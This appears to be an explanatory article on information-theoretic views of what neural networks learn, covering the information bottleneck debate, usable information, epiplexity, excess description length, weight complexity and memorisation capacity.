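The first term penalizes all the information Z keeps about the input X, and the second rewards the information Z keeps about the output Y, weighted by β. Suppose X is a whole number from 0 to 15, with all 16 equally likely, and Y is whether the number is odd. Keeping the whole number gives 4 − β, keeping only its last binary digit gives 1 − β, and keeping nothing gives 0. The lowest value is best, so keeping the whole number is never the best choice, and the best choice is to keep only the last digit when β is above 1 and nothing when β is below 1.

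Tishby later proposed that deep networks approach this optimum in two phases as they train. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for these phases in small networks that sorted 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits into two classes. They plotted I(X;Z) against I(Y;Z) for each layer during training. The layers first gained information about the output in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase.

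Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the second phase to randomness in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates each change to the weights from a small batch of examples. Once the error is small, the random part of each change outweighs the useful part, and the weights change mostly at random. They believed the resulting compression was largely why deep networks can avoid overfitting. If they were right, a falling I(X;Z) would be a sign that a network was learning to generalise.

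### The dispute over the compression phase

The first objection is that the true I(X;Z) can't fall in networks like these. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. The networks add no random noise, so an input always produces the same activations. Their neurons use tanh, a function whose output lies between −1 and 1 and is different for every input. For almost any weights, different patterns therefore produce different activations, even if the difference is tiny, and the activations identify the pattern exactly. With 4,096 equally likely patterns, I(X;Z) is log₂ 4096 = 12 bits in every layer before, during and after training. With continuous inputs, it is infinite.

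Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's information estimate changed because they sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, which made outputs such as 0.991 and 0.992 count as the same. The estimate fell because more and more patterns landed in the same bins.

*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) traced this crowding to tanh. As the weights grow during training, most outputs get close to −1 or 1 and end up in the two outermost bins, so the binned information in a single neuron falls to about 1 bit. ReLU, which many practical networks use instead, turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. It has no upper limit, so large outputs keep spreading out. When Saxe and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers.

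They also found that tanh networks compressed just as much when every update used the whole training set, which removes the randomness that the theory says causes compression. Compression was neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation. Binned information can also differ between networks that compute exactly the same function, which shouldn't happen if it tracks behaviour. In a linear network, for example, doubling the weights into a layer and halving the weights out of it leaves every output unchanged but spreads the layer's activations over more bins.

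Goldfeld and colleagues made the mutual information meaningful by adding a little random noise to every neuron, which blurs tiny differences between activations. Small amounts of noise hardly changed the number of errors on handwritten digits. In the noisy tanh network, I(X;Z) fell when the activations for inputs of the same class gathered into tight clusters. The binned estimates from earlier experiments tracked the same clustering. When they constrained the weights so that few neurons reached their limits, the clusters and the compression both disappeared, but accuracy on new inputs was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, the loss on new inputs was rising late in training while two layers compressed.

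Activation functions don't fully explain compression, though. Goldfeld and colleagues also saw it in a linear network and in a tiny network with a variant of ReLU. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both phases in a ReLU network trained on handwritten digits, using a different estimator. Saxe and colleagues found some support for the original intuition, since their networks did discard information about the part of the input that was irrelevant to the task. But the networks did this while fitting the data, and the total information about the input could rise at the same time. The total is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has discarded irrelevant information.

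### The information bottleneck in large language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, applied the theory to language models with billions of parameters. Binning every neuron would take far too much memory at that size, so they used a "soft-entropy" estimator:

1. Run the model on 10,000 passages of web text. For each token, scale the activations at each layer to length 1, so that only their direction matters.
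2. Pick 100 random directions, measure how closely the activations point towards each, and convert the results into 100 probabilities that add up to 1.
3. Average these probabilities over all tokens and compute the entropy of the average, which is high if the activations point in many directions. Divide by log 100 to get a number between 0 and 1, and average over the layers.
4. Do the same for each value of X separately, such as all the occurrences of "river", and subtract the results from the overall figure, weighted by how common each value is:

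I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z | X = x)

If the activations for "river" all point one way and those for "bank" another, the information is high.

Ideally, X would be all the text up to the current point and Y all the text after it. But almost every long passage occurs only once, which leaves nothing to average. Conklin and colleagues therefore used n-grams, or runs of n tokens, with X as the last one, two, three or four tokens and Y as the same number of following tokens. They call I(X;Z) "complexity", I(Y;Z) "expressivity", and expressivity divided by complexity "optimality". A ratio of 1 is supposed to mean that everything the model keeps about the input helps predict the output.

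The name is too strong, because computing the true information bottleneck optimum for a language model is intractable. Conklin and colleagues instead used the line where complexity equals expressivity, which they acknowledge is a looser limit. Even that limit doesn't strictly hold when X is just the last token, because activations can also carry information about the next token from words further back. The estimator also has the same weakness as binning. A language model's activations are a fixed function of the text, and the blurring that makes the information finite happens in the estimator, not in the model. The safest interpretation is the one Goldfeld and colleagues gave for binning, that the numbers measure how tightly activations cluster. Conklin and colleagues claim only that the estimates are useful for comparing models on the same text.

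OLMo2 is a family of models whose developers released copies saved at many points during training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, complexity and expressivity both rose at first. Then, as the loss levelled off, complexity fell while expressivity held steady. The 32-billion version did much the same, but the 1-billion version never got close to the line. When X and Y covered three or four tokens, complexity and expressivity both fell as the loss levelled off.

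Conklin and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to compress so much data. Pythia is an older family of models trained on less than a tenth as much text. Its 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while its 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding when training ended. This fits their suggestion if compression depends on the amount of data relative to model size, but it means that size alone doesn't determine whether a model compresses.

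They then compared the measures for 47 open models from six families with the models' average scores on six benchmarks. The table gives rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the models. The first three measures use single tokens.

| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

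Expressivity alone was no use for predicting scores, while the ratio was moderately useful. Preference information did best. To measure it, Conklin and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which raters had preferred, and estimated how much the activations revealed about which answer was which. The preferred answers in this dataset were often the more relevant or correct ones. It is no great surprise that models whose activations separate good answers from bad ones also get more test questions right. (Whether a model uses this information when it answers is a different matter.)

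The ratio failed to predict one of the six benchmarks, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. IFEval scores had a correlation of 0.07 with the ratio and 0.39 with preference information. Conklin and colleagues give the plausible explanation that models acquire general knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict text, and learn to follow instructions mostly in later training. That later training consistently raised preference information in Meta's Llama models, but among Google's Gemma models it clearly did so only in the newest generation.

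### How much the 47 models can show

The correlation of 0.52 is weaker evidence than it would be if it came from 47 independent models. The models come from six families, and those in the same family share much of their data and training methods, so there are far fewer than 47 independent cases. If one family happens to have both high ratios and high scores, its many points on the graph should count as only one observation. A better test would be to fit the relationship on five families and predict the sixth.

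Model size could also explain the correlation. Conklin and colleagues computed correlations that control for the number of parameters, but they report them only in a figure. This control is incomplete because the amount and quality of the training data also affect scores, and the Pythia curves suggest that the amount of data affects compression as well.

Conklin and colleagues measured the ratio for every model on the same sample of web text. As a check, they repeated the training curve of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model with two other kinds of text and saw the two phases each time. This suggests that the phases don't depend on the web text, but it doesn't show that the 47 models would keep their order on other text. The correlations that Huang and colleagues found depended heavily on the choice of text.

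Finally, nobody changed the ratio to see whether the scores would change. Conklin and colleagues propose using it to decide when to stop pretraining or which saved copy of a model to keep, but leave testing this to future work. It would have to do better than loss, which is simpler to compute and was much more closely related to scores in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, although with different models and benchmarks. A more direct experiment could train two otherwise identical models, penalise complexity in one, and see which does better at the same loss. This is possible because the soft-entropy estimator is differentiable, so a training algorithm can push its value up or down.

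## The view that information depends on what a learner can extract

The classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Mutual information includes every dependence between two variables, however long it would take to work out, and Kolmogorov complexity does not account for how long the shortest program takes to run. Real networks can do only a limited amount of computation on each input, and their developers can afford only a limited amount of training. Some researchers therefore argue that the information in data depends on the learner, since one learner can find structure in a file that another cannot distinguish from noise.

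### Usable information

Suppose spies think there is a 50% chance that an army will attack tomorrow, and they intercept an encrypted message that says whether it will. The message is encrypted with RSA, which uses a public key to encrypt and a secret key to decrypt. With unlimited computing power, the spies could work out the secret key from the public one and read the message. The encrypted message therefore has 1 bit of mutual information with the army's decision, the same as the plain text, even though spies with any real computer would learn nothing from it.

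Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, used a similar example to argue for a different measure. It starts with a choice of predictors, V, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain design. Uncertainty is then the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ 1/f(Y | X)

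H_V(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that don't see X. Usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Let V be the set of ordinary text classifiers. Without the page, they can do no better than give an attack a probability of one half, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. The enciphered page doesn't help them, so H_V(Y | X) is also 1 bit and the usable information is 0. Once somebody deciphers the page, H_V(Y | X) drops to nearly 0 and the usable information rises to nearly 1 bit. Computation can therefore increase usable information, although by the data processing inequality it can't increase mutual information.

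The same thing can happen inside a network. Let two activations each be 0 or 1 independently at random, with equal probability, and let the correct answer be whether they differ. Together they determine the answer, so they have 1 bit of mutual information with it. But no linear classifier can get a lower log loss than guessing, so if V is the set of linear classifiers, the usable information is 0. If the next layer computes whether the two activations differ, a linear classifier can read off the answer, and the usable information is 1 bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out more generally that a representation can have high total information about something but low usable information.

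If V contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of noise, usable information amounts to the share of variance explained, a standard regression statistic, multiplied by the variance. It is easier to estimate than mutual information because a researcher only has to train predictors from V, and Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error for a given number of samples. Unlike mutual information, it depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Two large primes have plenty of usable information about their product, but the product has almost none about the primes. Usable information can't be negative on average, but *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that its value for a single example can be, when the prediction would have been better without the input.

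The weakness is that V limits what a predictor can compute but not how anyone would find that predictor. Suppose V contains every network of a certain size and the army always uses the same secret key. Some network in V has that key built into its weights and can decipher the page, so the usable information is 1 bit after all, even though no feasible training would produce that network. Finzi and colleagues raise this objection in general terms. They also object that H_V measures only what stays unpredictable, while they want to measure how much there is to learn.

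### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Their own measure, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity"), comes from a two-part code with a time limit. Consider all programs P that can compute the probability of a dataset X, and generate samples like it, within time T. Let P* be the one that minimises the total

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The two parts of that minimum have separate names:

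epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = average of log₂ 1/P*(X)

Epiplexity is meant to count the structure a learner can find in the data, and time-bounded entropy the part that looks random to it. If the only programs are the 30-bit rule "alternate" and the 5-bit rule "toss a fair coin" from the earlier example, the two parts for strings of As and Bs are as follows:

| Data | Best program | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) |
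|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 alternating letters | alternate | 30 | 0 |
| 1,000 coin tosses | toss a fair coin | 5 | 1,000 |
| ABABABAB | toss a fair coin | 5 | 8 |

Neither long string has much epiplexity, because a short program captures everything predictable about it. Epiplexity also depends on the amount of data, as the last row shows, and usually increases as a dataset grows.

The time limit matters most for data that only look random. A secure pseudorandom generator can stretch a secret seed of 256 random bits into a million bits. The output has a Shannon entropy of at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it, but no fast program can tell the output from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that such output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy, here about a million bits, and almost no epiplexity.

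Much less has been proved about structured data. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), then some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size. This is a weak guarantee, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20. The claim that real data contain a great deal of learnable structure therefore depends on measurements.

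### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only neural networks. They describe a network by the training run that produced it and count that run's computation towards the time limit. In practice, this rules out a program with the secret key written into it. The formal definition would allow such a program, because it limits only how long P takes to run.

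The simpler estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which comes from the prequential code:

S ≈ Σ [log₂ 1/P_i(x_i) − log₂ 1/P_final(x_i)]

Here P_i is the network just before it trains on item x_i. The loss never falls on noise and falls almost at once on a trivial pattern, so the area is small in both cases. A long, steady decline gives a large area. The researchers try different model sizes and amounts of training, and keep the combination that gives the shortest total description within the compute budget.

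This estimate isn't rigorous, partly because it subtracts one upper bound from another. Suppose the shortest description of the model and data together is 100 bits, and the shortest description of the data given the model is 80, so the model accounts for 20. A real code might need 110 and 105 bits, giving an estimate of 5, or 130 and 82, giving 48. The subtraction also relies on a theorem about programs with unlimited running time. Even if some program for the model has the estimated length, it might take far longer to run than the time limit allows.

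The more careful method is requential coding, which Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe in full. It involves a teacher network, which trains on the real data, and a student network, which trains only on text that it generated itself:

1. A sender and a receiver start with identical copies of the untrained student and the same random seed, so both can generate the same numbered list of candidate texts from the student.
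2. The sender, who also has the teacher, picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen texts as varied and as likely as the teacher's own.
3. The sender transmits only the candidate's number.
4. Both train their copies of the student on that text, and then repeat the process with the updated student.

The cost of each step is roughly the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the teacher Q from the student P, which measures how far their predictions differ:

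KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log₂ [Q(x)/P(x)]

If the teacher gives A a probability of 3/4 and the student gives it 1/2, the divergence is 0.19 bits, whereas a prequential code would use 1 bit for the letter. On coin tosses, both give 1/2 and the divergence is 0, so randomness in the data adds almost nothing to the code's length. Picking candidates this way would take far too long for a large model, but researchers need only the length of the code, which they can compute by training both networks and adding up the divergences.

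For networks with 100 million parameters, Qiu and colleagues found that requential coding produced codes 10 to 100 times shorter per token than prequential coding. The code length is a true upper bound on the student's description length, but not on the teacher's. It never shrinks during training, so it still counts anything the student learned and later forgot. Larger networks reached the same loss with shorter codes, so the estimate depends on the learner even when the data and the loss stay the same. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the extra computation that larger networks use.

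The area under the loss curve was usually several times larger than the requential estimate, but the two mostly ranked datasets in the same order. Finzi and colleagues recommend the area for rough comparisons because requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long, though they don't guarantee that the rankings will always agree. According to *Compositional Objectives* (2026), neither method naturally gives a signal that takes little compute to calculate and could guide training from one batch to the next.

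### Three paradoxes

Finzi and colleagues argue for epiplexity by listing three conclusions people draw from classical theory that seem to conflict with experience. One is that a deterministic process can't add information. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules and the training method fit into a short program, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained network contains hardly any information, even though it plays better than any human.

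They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The first row determines the final one, so given the first, the final row's Shannon entropy is 0 for every rule. The models' results were very different:

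| Rule | Loss during training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fell quickly, then levelled off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Hardly fell | Low | High |
| 54 | Kept falling slowly | High | Medium |

The three programs are almost the same length and take the same time to run, but they differ in how much a model can learn about their output. Epiplexity reflects this difference.

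The next paradox is that the order of data shouldn't affect its total information, because the entropy of X plus that of Y given X equals the entropy of Y plus that of X given Y. But predicting two primes and then their product is much easier than predicting the product and then the primes. The researchers trained models on chess games from the website Lichess, with the final board placed either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the board is harder than working out the board from the moves, which is routine. With enough computation, the board-first order had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity. With little computation, there was no gap, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns that both orders share.

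The last paradox concerns the claim that a model trained to predict data can at best copy the process that produced them, and so can't learn anything the process didn't contain. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's counterexample is a murder mystery. The author can choose the murderer first and then plant clues, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to infer it from the clues.

Finzi and colleagues built a simple version. Each text began with a table of the probabilities that any of eight symbols would follow any other, then continued with a sequence of 512 symbols drawn from that table. A model only had to look up the probabilities when the whole table was visible, and only had to estimate them from the sequence when the whole table was hidden. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was hidden and the model needed both skills, even though the program that generated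 the texts never estimated anything.

In another experiment on rule 54, one type of model predicted the final row directly, while another wrote out the rows in between. With a small compute budget, the direct type gave the shorter description, and epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step type suddenly gave the shorter description and epiplexity dropped, probably because the model had learned the automaton's short rule. The data therefore had more structure for a weak learner than for a strong one. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be rare in natural data, where models can seldom learn a simple underlying rule. Still, a ranking of datasets by epiplexity holds only for a given compute budget.

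### Whether more structure means better transfer

The hope is that epiplexity will predict out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, which is how well a model does on tasks unlike its training data. The reasoning is that if a model has to build more internal structure to predict its training data, it will have more to reuse on other tasks. Loss can't measure how much structure the model has built, because it measures only what the model failed to predict.

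As a test, the researchers fine-tuned both chess models on two new tasks, solving puzzles and judging how far ahead one side is. The board-first model, which had the higher epiplexity, was clearly better at judging positions but only equalled the other at puzzles. Its advantage at judging positions could also have come from familiarity with the notation. That task presents a board in the same notation as the training games, and the board-first model had learned to use that notation as its starting point, while the other had only learned to produce it at the end of a game.

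They also found that, with equal computation, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact shade of each pixel. Qiu and colleagues later also found more learnable structure in text than in images, and very little in random or repeating strings. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images. But text and images differ in many other ways that could also explain this, and people usually state tasks in words. In estimates for much larger datasets, epiplexity rose significantly when the images were encoded as symbols for whole patches instead of as single pixels, so the format also matters.

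The remaining evidence concerns Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), which favours training data from sources on which the loss is falling fastest. In earlier experiments, a model with 1.3 billion parameters did better on seven tasks and two unfamiliar collections of text when ADO chose its data than when it sampled the data in their natural proportions. Finzi and colleagues calculated that the data chosen by ADO also had higher epiplexity. This nearly follows from how ADO chooses data, since data on which the loss keeps falling tend to have a large area under the curve. Comparing two ways of choosing data also can't show that the higher epiplexity caused the better scores.

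Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity a measure of the amount of structure, and write that the structures "may or may not be relevant to the particular downstream task of interest". For example, swapping "safe" and "dangerous" throughout a corpus would leave the loss curve unchanged, so the estimated epiplexity would not change either. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Su, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, describes the link to out-of-distribution (OOD) performance as "largely untested" before testing it. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (2026) disputes inferring performance on a particular task from such a measure.

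### Excess description length

Epiplexity is supposed to describe a dataset. Excess description length (EDL) describes a single training run, usually one that fine-tunes an existing model on examples with correct answers. Donoway and colleagues define it as

EDL = Σ loss on each new example − n × L_test

where n is the number of examples and L_test is the final model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. The sum is the prequential code length of the answers, so it counts each example once, just before the model first trains on it.

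Suppose a model's losses on five successive examples are 4, 3, 2.5, 2.2 and 2.1 bits, and its final test loss is 2.0 bits. The losses add up to 13.8 bits. The final model would need 5 × 2.0 = 10 bits for five new examples. The EDL is the difference, so the model has absorbed 3.8 bits of predictive information about the task.

Subtracting the loss on new examples keeps memorisation out of the total. If the model trained repeatedly on the five examples until its loss fell to 0.5 bits on each, encoding them would take 2.5 bits. Subtracting that amount, as in the regret measure that Yang and colleagues use, would give 11.3 bits instead of 3.8. The difference of 7.5 bits is five times the gap between the test loss and the training loss. Regret therefore includes what the model memorised, which helps explain why it correlates with the generalisation gap.

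For example, suppose each answer is one of four options drawn at random. With a well-calibrated model, each new answer takes 2 bits to encode, both during training and afterwards. The five training examples take 10 bits and five new ones would also take 10, so the EDL is 0. But a model that memorised all five training answers perfectly could have a regret of 10 bits.

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL can't be negative on average, as long as no training step is expected to worsen predictions on new examples. Overfitting breaks this condition. If too much training raised the test loss in the example to 3.0, the EDL would be 13.8 − 15 = −1.2 bits.

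EDL also depends on the training method. With a lower learning rate, the five losses might be 4, 3.8, 3.5, 3 and 2.5. If further passes over the same examples then brought the test loss down to 2.0 as before, the EDL would be 6.8 bits instead of 3.8, even though the final model would predict new examples equally well. Donoway and colleagues consider this dependence desirable, because training methods do differ in how efficiently they use data. But it makes comparisons fair only between runs that use the same method, and it means that EDL isn't the size of the smallest program or change that would have reached the same performance.

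### What a few examples can teach

The rest of the argument uses toy models, which are simple enough to work out exactly. One of them shows how much a single example can do. Suppose a model already knows 16 rules, no two of which give the same answer to any question, but doesn't know which rule to use. One example takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits to encode and shows which rule to use. The EDL is only 4 bits, but the model saves 4 bits on every later question, or 4,000 bits over a thousand questions. This is how a little training could bring out a skill that a model already has.

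An example with k equally likely answers adds at most log₂ k bits to the EDL. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so Donoway and colleagues are mistaken when they write that an answer with low entropy can still have high mutual information with the correct rule. A yes-or-no answer can single out one rule in 1,024 only if that answer had a probability of 1/1024, and encoding it then takes 10 bits. On average, a yes-or-no answer gives at most 1 bit.

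Another toy model shows that rare cases barely affect EDL, as with average loss. A rule that saves 1 bit on 1% of questions adds at most 0.01 bits of EDL per example, so EDL can be small even when behaviour on unusual inputs changes a lot.

A skill may also consist of many separate pieces. Suppose that a task covers K topics, that one example is enough to learn a topic, and that knowing the topic saves Δ bits per question. If examples come from random topics, then after n examples

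EDL ≈ KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

With 100 topics and a saving of 1 bit each, this gives the following totals:

| Examples | EDL (bits) | EDL per example (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 179 | 53 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

EDL per example rises at first because the final model improves on a larger share of questions with each new topic. It peaks at about 1.79 examples per topic, when the model has seen about five-sixths of the topics, and then falls because most examples repeat what the model already knows.

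The last toy model separates learning a skill from learning the answer format. If every answer has to begin with "The answer is", a model quickly learns the phrase, which produces an early burst of EDL unrelated to the skill. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the loss on the answer itself.

### Signs that a skill was already there

From these cases, Donoway and colleagues derive signs of whether training has elicited a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. When training elicits a skill, the EDL per example should fall from the start as the dataset grows, and the total EDL should be small relative to the improvement in performance. When training teaches a new skill, the EDL per example should rise before it falls, and the total should be large.

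Another sign comes from adapters, small sets of extra weights that people train instead of the whole model. They begin to do worse than full fine-tuning when they have to absorb too many bits per weight. Donoway and colleagues report that this happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per weight when training elicits a skill the model already has, and at more than 1 bit per weight when it teaches a new one, but they have no theory that explains these values.

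Their most convincing evidence comes from an intervention in which they first taught models a skill such as multiplication, then measured EDL on a task that required it. This changed the task from one that seemed to need teaching to one that seemed to need only elicitation, and reduced the amount of information needed by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the experimenters controlled which skills the models had beforehand, the change is hard to attribute to some other difference between models. Shuffling the answers brought the EDL close to zero, as the theory predicts.

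*Bits That Count* (2026) extends the experiments to reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights, which closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 32 bits each, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, so training is unlikely to have put a complex new skill into them.

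The distinction is probably one of degree, though. In the toy model with separate topics, a skill with only two missing pieces reaches its peak after three or four examples. An experimenter whose smallest dataset had ten examples would see only the fall and conclude that the model already had the skill. Measuring EDL also requires examples with correct answers, so it can reveal a latent skill only if somebody already suspects what the skill is.

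EDL also doesn't show what a model has learned. Donoway and colleagues call it "a statistical notion of information, rather than a semantic one", and note that a model could improve its predictions by the same amount by understanding a task or by exploiting a superficial pattern.

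## The view that the complexity of trained weights shows what was learned

Everything a network keeps from its training is in its weights, so some researchers measure the weights directly, hoping to distinguish networks that have the same loss. One network might fit its training examples by memorising them and another by finding a general rule, which should take fewer bits. If so, the complexity of the weights could show how a network will handle new inputs.

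People use "the information in the weights" to mean three different quantities: the entropy of the stored numbers, the number of bits needed to specify weights that work, and the information the weights contain about the training set. These can differ greatly for the same network.

### The entropy of the stored numbers

Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent (the number's rough size) and 7 for the fraction (its finer digits). Finn's *In search of wasted bits* reports an entropy of about 10.6 bits per weight in models from several developers. The sign and fraction used nearly all their bits, but the exponent used only 2.6 of its 8, because most weights are similar in size.

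This helps people who want smaller files, but it is almost no guide to what a model does. The exponent's entropy varied by only about 0.05 bits across four developers and a hundredfold range of model sizes, although such models differ greatly in ability. An untrained network whose starting weights are random draws from a single bell curve would have nearly the same total entropy, about 10.5 bits. Entropy also counts every digit equally, whether or not it matters, even though several developers release models in an 8-bit format with only 3 fraction bits.

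### The bits needed to specify working weights

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, argue that a weight is informative about a task only if changing it affects the loss. Suppose a weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the network works as long as the weight stays inside a window 1/8 wide. The range holds 16 such windows, so it takes 4 bits to specify one. If the window is 1/2 wide, it takes only 2 bits.

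Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied this idea to whole networks in 1993. They added random noise to the weights and counted the bits needed to send both the noisy weights and the training labels. More noise makes the weights cheaper to send but the labels more expensive, because the predictions get worse. Achille and colleagues put the trade-off in a more general form:

C = average of L(w) over Q + β KL(Q‖P)

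P is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and Q is one chosen afterwards. L(w) is the total loss on the training labels, and the KL term is the coding length of the weights. In the example, P covers the whole range and Q covers the window. Suppose the loss is 10 bits with the narrow window and 13 with the wide one. With β = 1, which gives Hinton and van Camp's total, the narrow window has the lower total (10 + 4 = 14, against 13 + 2 = 15), but with β = 2 the wide one does (13 + 4 = 17, against 10 + 8 = 18).

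The information in the weights is then the KL term at the best trade-off. It changes with β, so a network has a curve of values instead of one. It also depends on P and on the allowed choices of Q, both set by the researcher. For one choice of P, the information averaged over possible training sets is the mutual information between the weights and the training set. When P and Q are both bell curves, the information depends largely on the curvature of the loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises as the weights move. Achille and colleagues found that a curvature measure for a small network learning to separate two classes of points rose as the boundary between the classes became more complicated.

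They also address the objection that a network's activations usually identify its input exactly. They add noise to the weights, up to a level that hardly affects the loss, and count only the information about the input that remains in the activations. Under their approximations, reducing the curvature measure for the weights also reduces this "effective" information in the activations.

### From short descriptions to fewer errors

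A short description can guarantee that a network generalises. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (Bernstein and Yue, 2021) gives a simple argument for this. If a network fits n yes-or-no labels after extracting fewer than n bits from the training set, it can't have just memorised the labels, so it must have learned some structure in them.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") make the argument precise. Draw a network's weights at random from P, and let p be the probability that it gets every training label right. Then, for all but a fraction δ of possible training sets, the networks that fit the training set have an average error rate on new examples of at most

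[ln(1/p) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

With 10,000 labels and δ = 1%, the bound on the error rate is 7% if one random network in 2^1,000 fits the labels. If only one in 2^10,000 fits them, as is roughly expected when the labels are coin tosses, the bound is 69%, which is worse than the 50% error rate of guessing.

A small number of bits therefore guarantees a low error rate, though the error rate can also be low when the number is large. The guarantee covers only new examples drawn from the same source as the training data. It is also an average over all the networks that fit that data, and training might produce an unusual one. Bernstein and Yue calculated such bounds for infinitely wide networks. The bounds were low enough to be informative, and they correlated with the error rates of real networks.

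### How much a network can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information about a training set the weights can hold. They trained small language models on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities. Encoding a token takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704. The sequences contain no patterns, so a model can encode one in fewer bits only by memorising some of it. If a model needs 100 bits to encode a training sequence, it has memorised the other 604. Morris and colleagues added up these savings across the training set, and kept enlarging the set until the total stopped growing.

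The total information stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight in models with 100,000 to 20 million weights. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits stored no information. These figures are lower bounds, because better training might fit more into the same weights.

The capacity of a weight also varies between settings. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the 3.6 bits with Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's earlier estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found 0.785 bits for small networks trained on random answers to arithmetic questions. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for an adapter on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Some of its largest training sets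 gave a reading of zero because the adapter had learned the general statistics of random tokens but hadn't yet got any sequence below 704 bits.

With real text, a model can also save bits by learning the language. Morris and colleagues therefore compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the smaller model needs 120, the smaller model has memorised 80 bits of it, which they call unintended memorisation. Once the training text contained more bits than a model could store, the model memorised less of each passage and its loss on new text began to fall.

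Morris and colleagues then used capacity to predict how well someone could tell whether a passage was in a model's training set by checking whether its loss is unusually low. They fitted a curve relating the success of this method to the ratio of capacity to dataset size, then used it to choose dataset sizes that should give larger models success scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model with 1.6 billion weights scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, and one with 124 million scored 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98. The middle prediction was clearly too high for both, but capacity did predict a behaviour in models much larger than those used to fit the curve.

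Capacity was less successful at predicting grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples early but starts to do well on new ones only much later. Song and Ye studied grokking in modular division, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a prime p, like the hours on a clock. Many networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the training set learned the general rule without any delay, so that capacity does not guarantee grokking.

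Speed mattered more than capacity. Song and Ye timed how long networks of each size took to memorise random answers and to learn real division. Across ten primes, the size at which memorising became faster than learning division had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, although the first size was typically 48% larger than the second. Capacity still helped to explain how fast networks memorised. By Song and Ye's fitted formula, a training set that fills 10% of a network's capacity takes about 37 passes to memorise, and one that fills 50% takes about 3,100.

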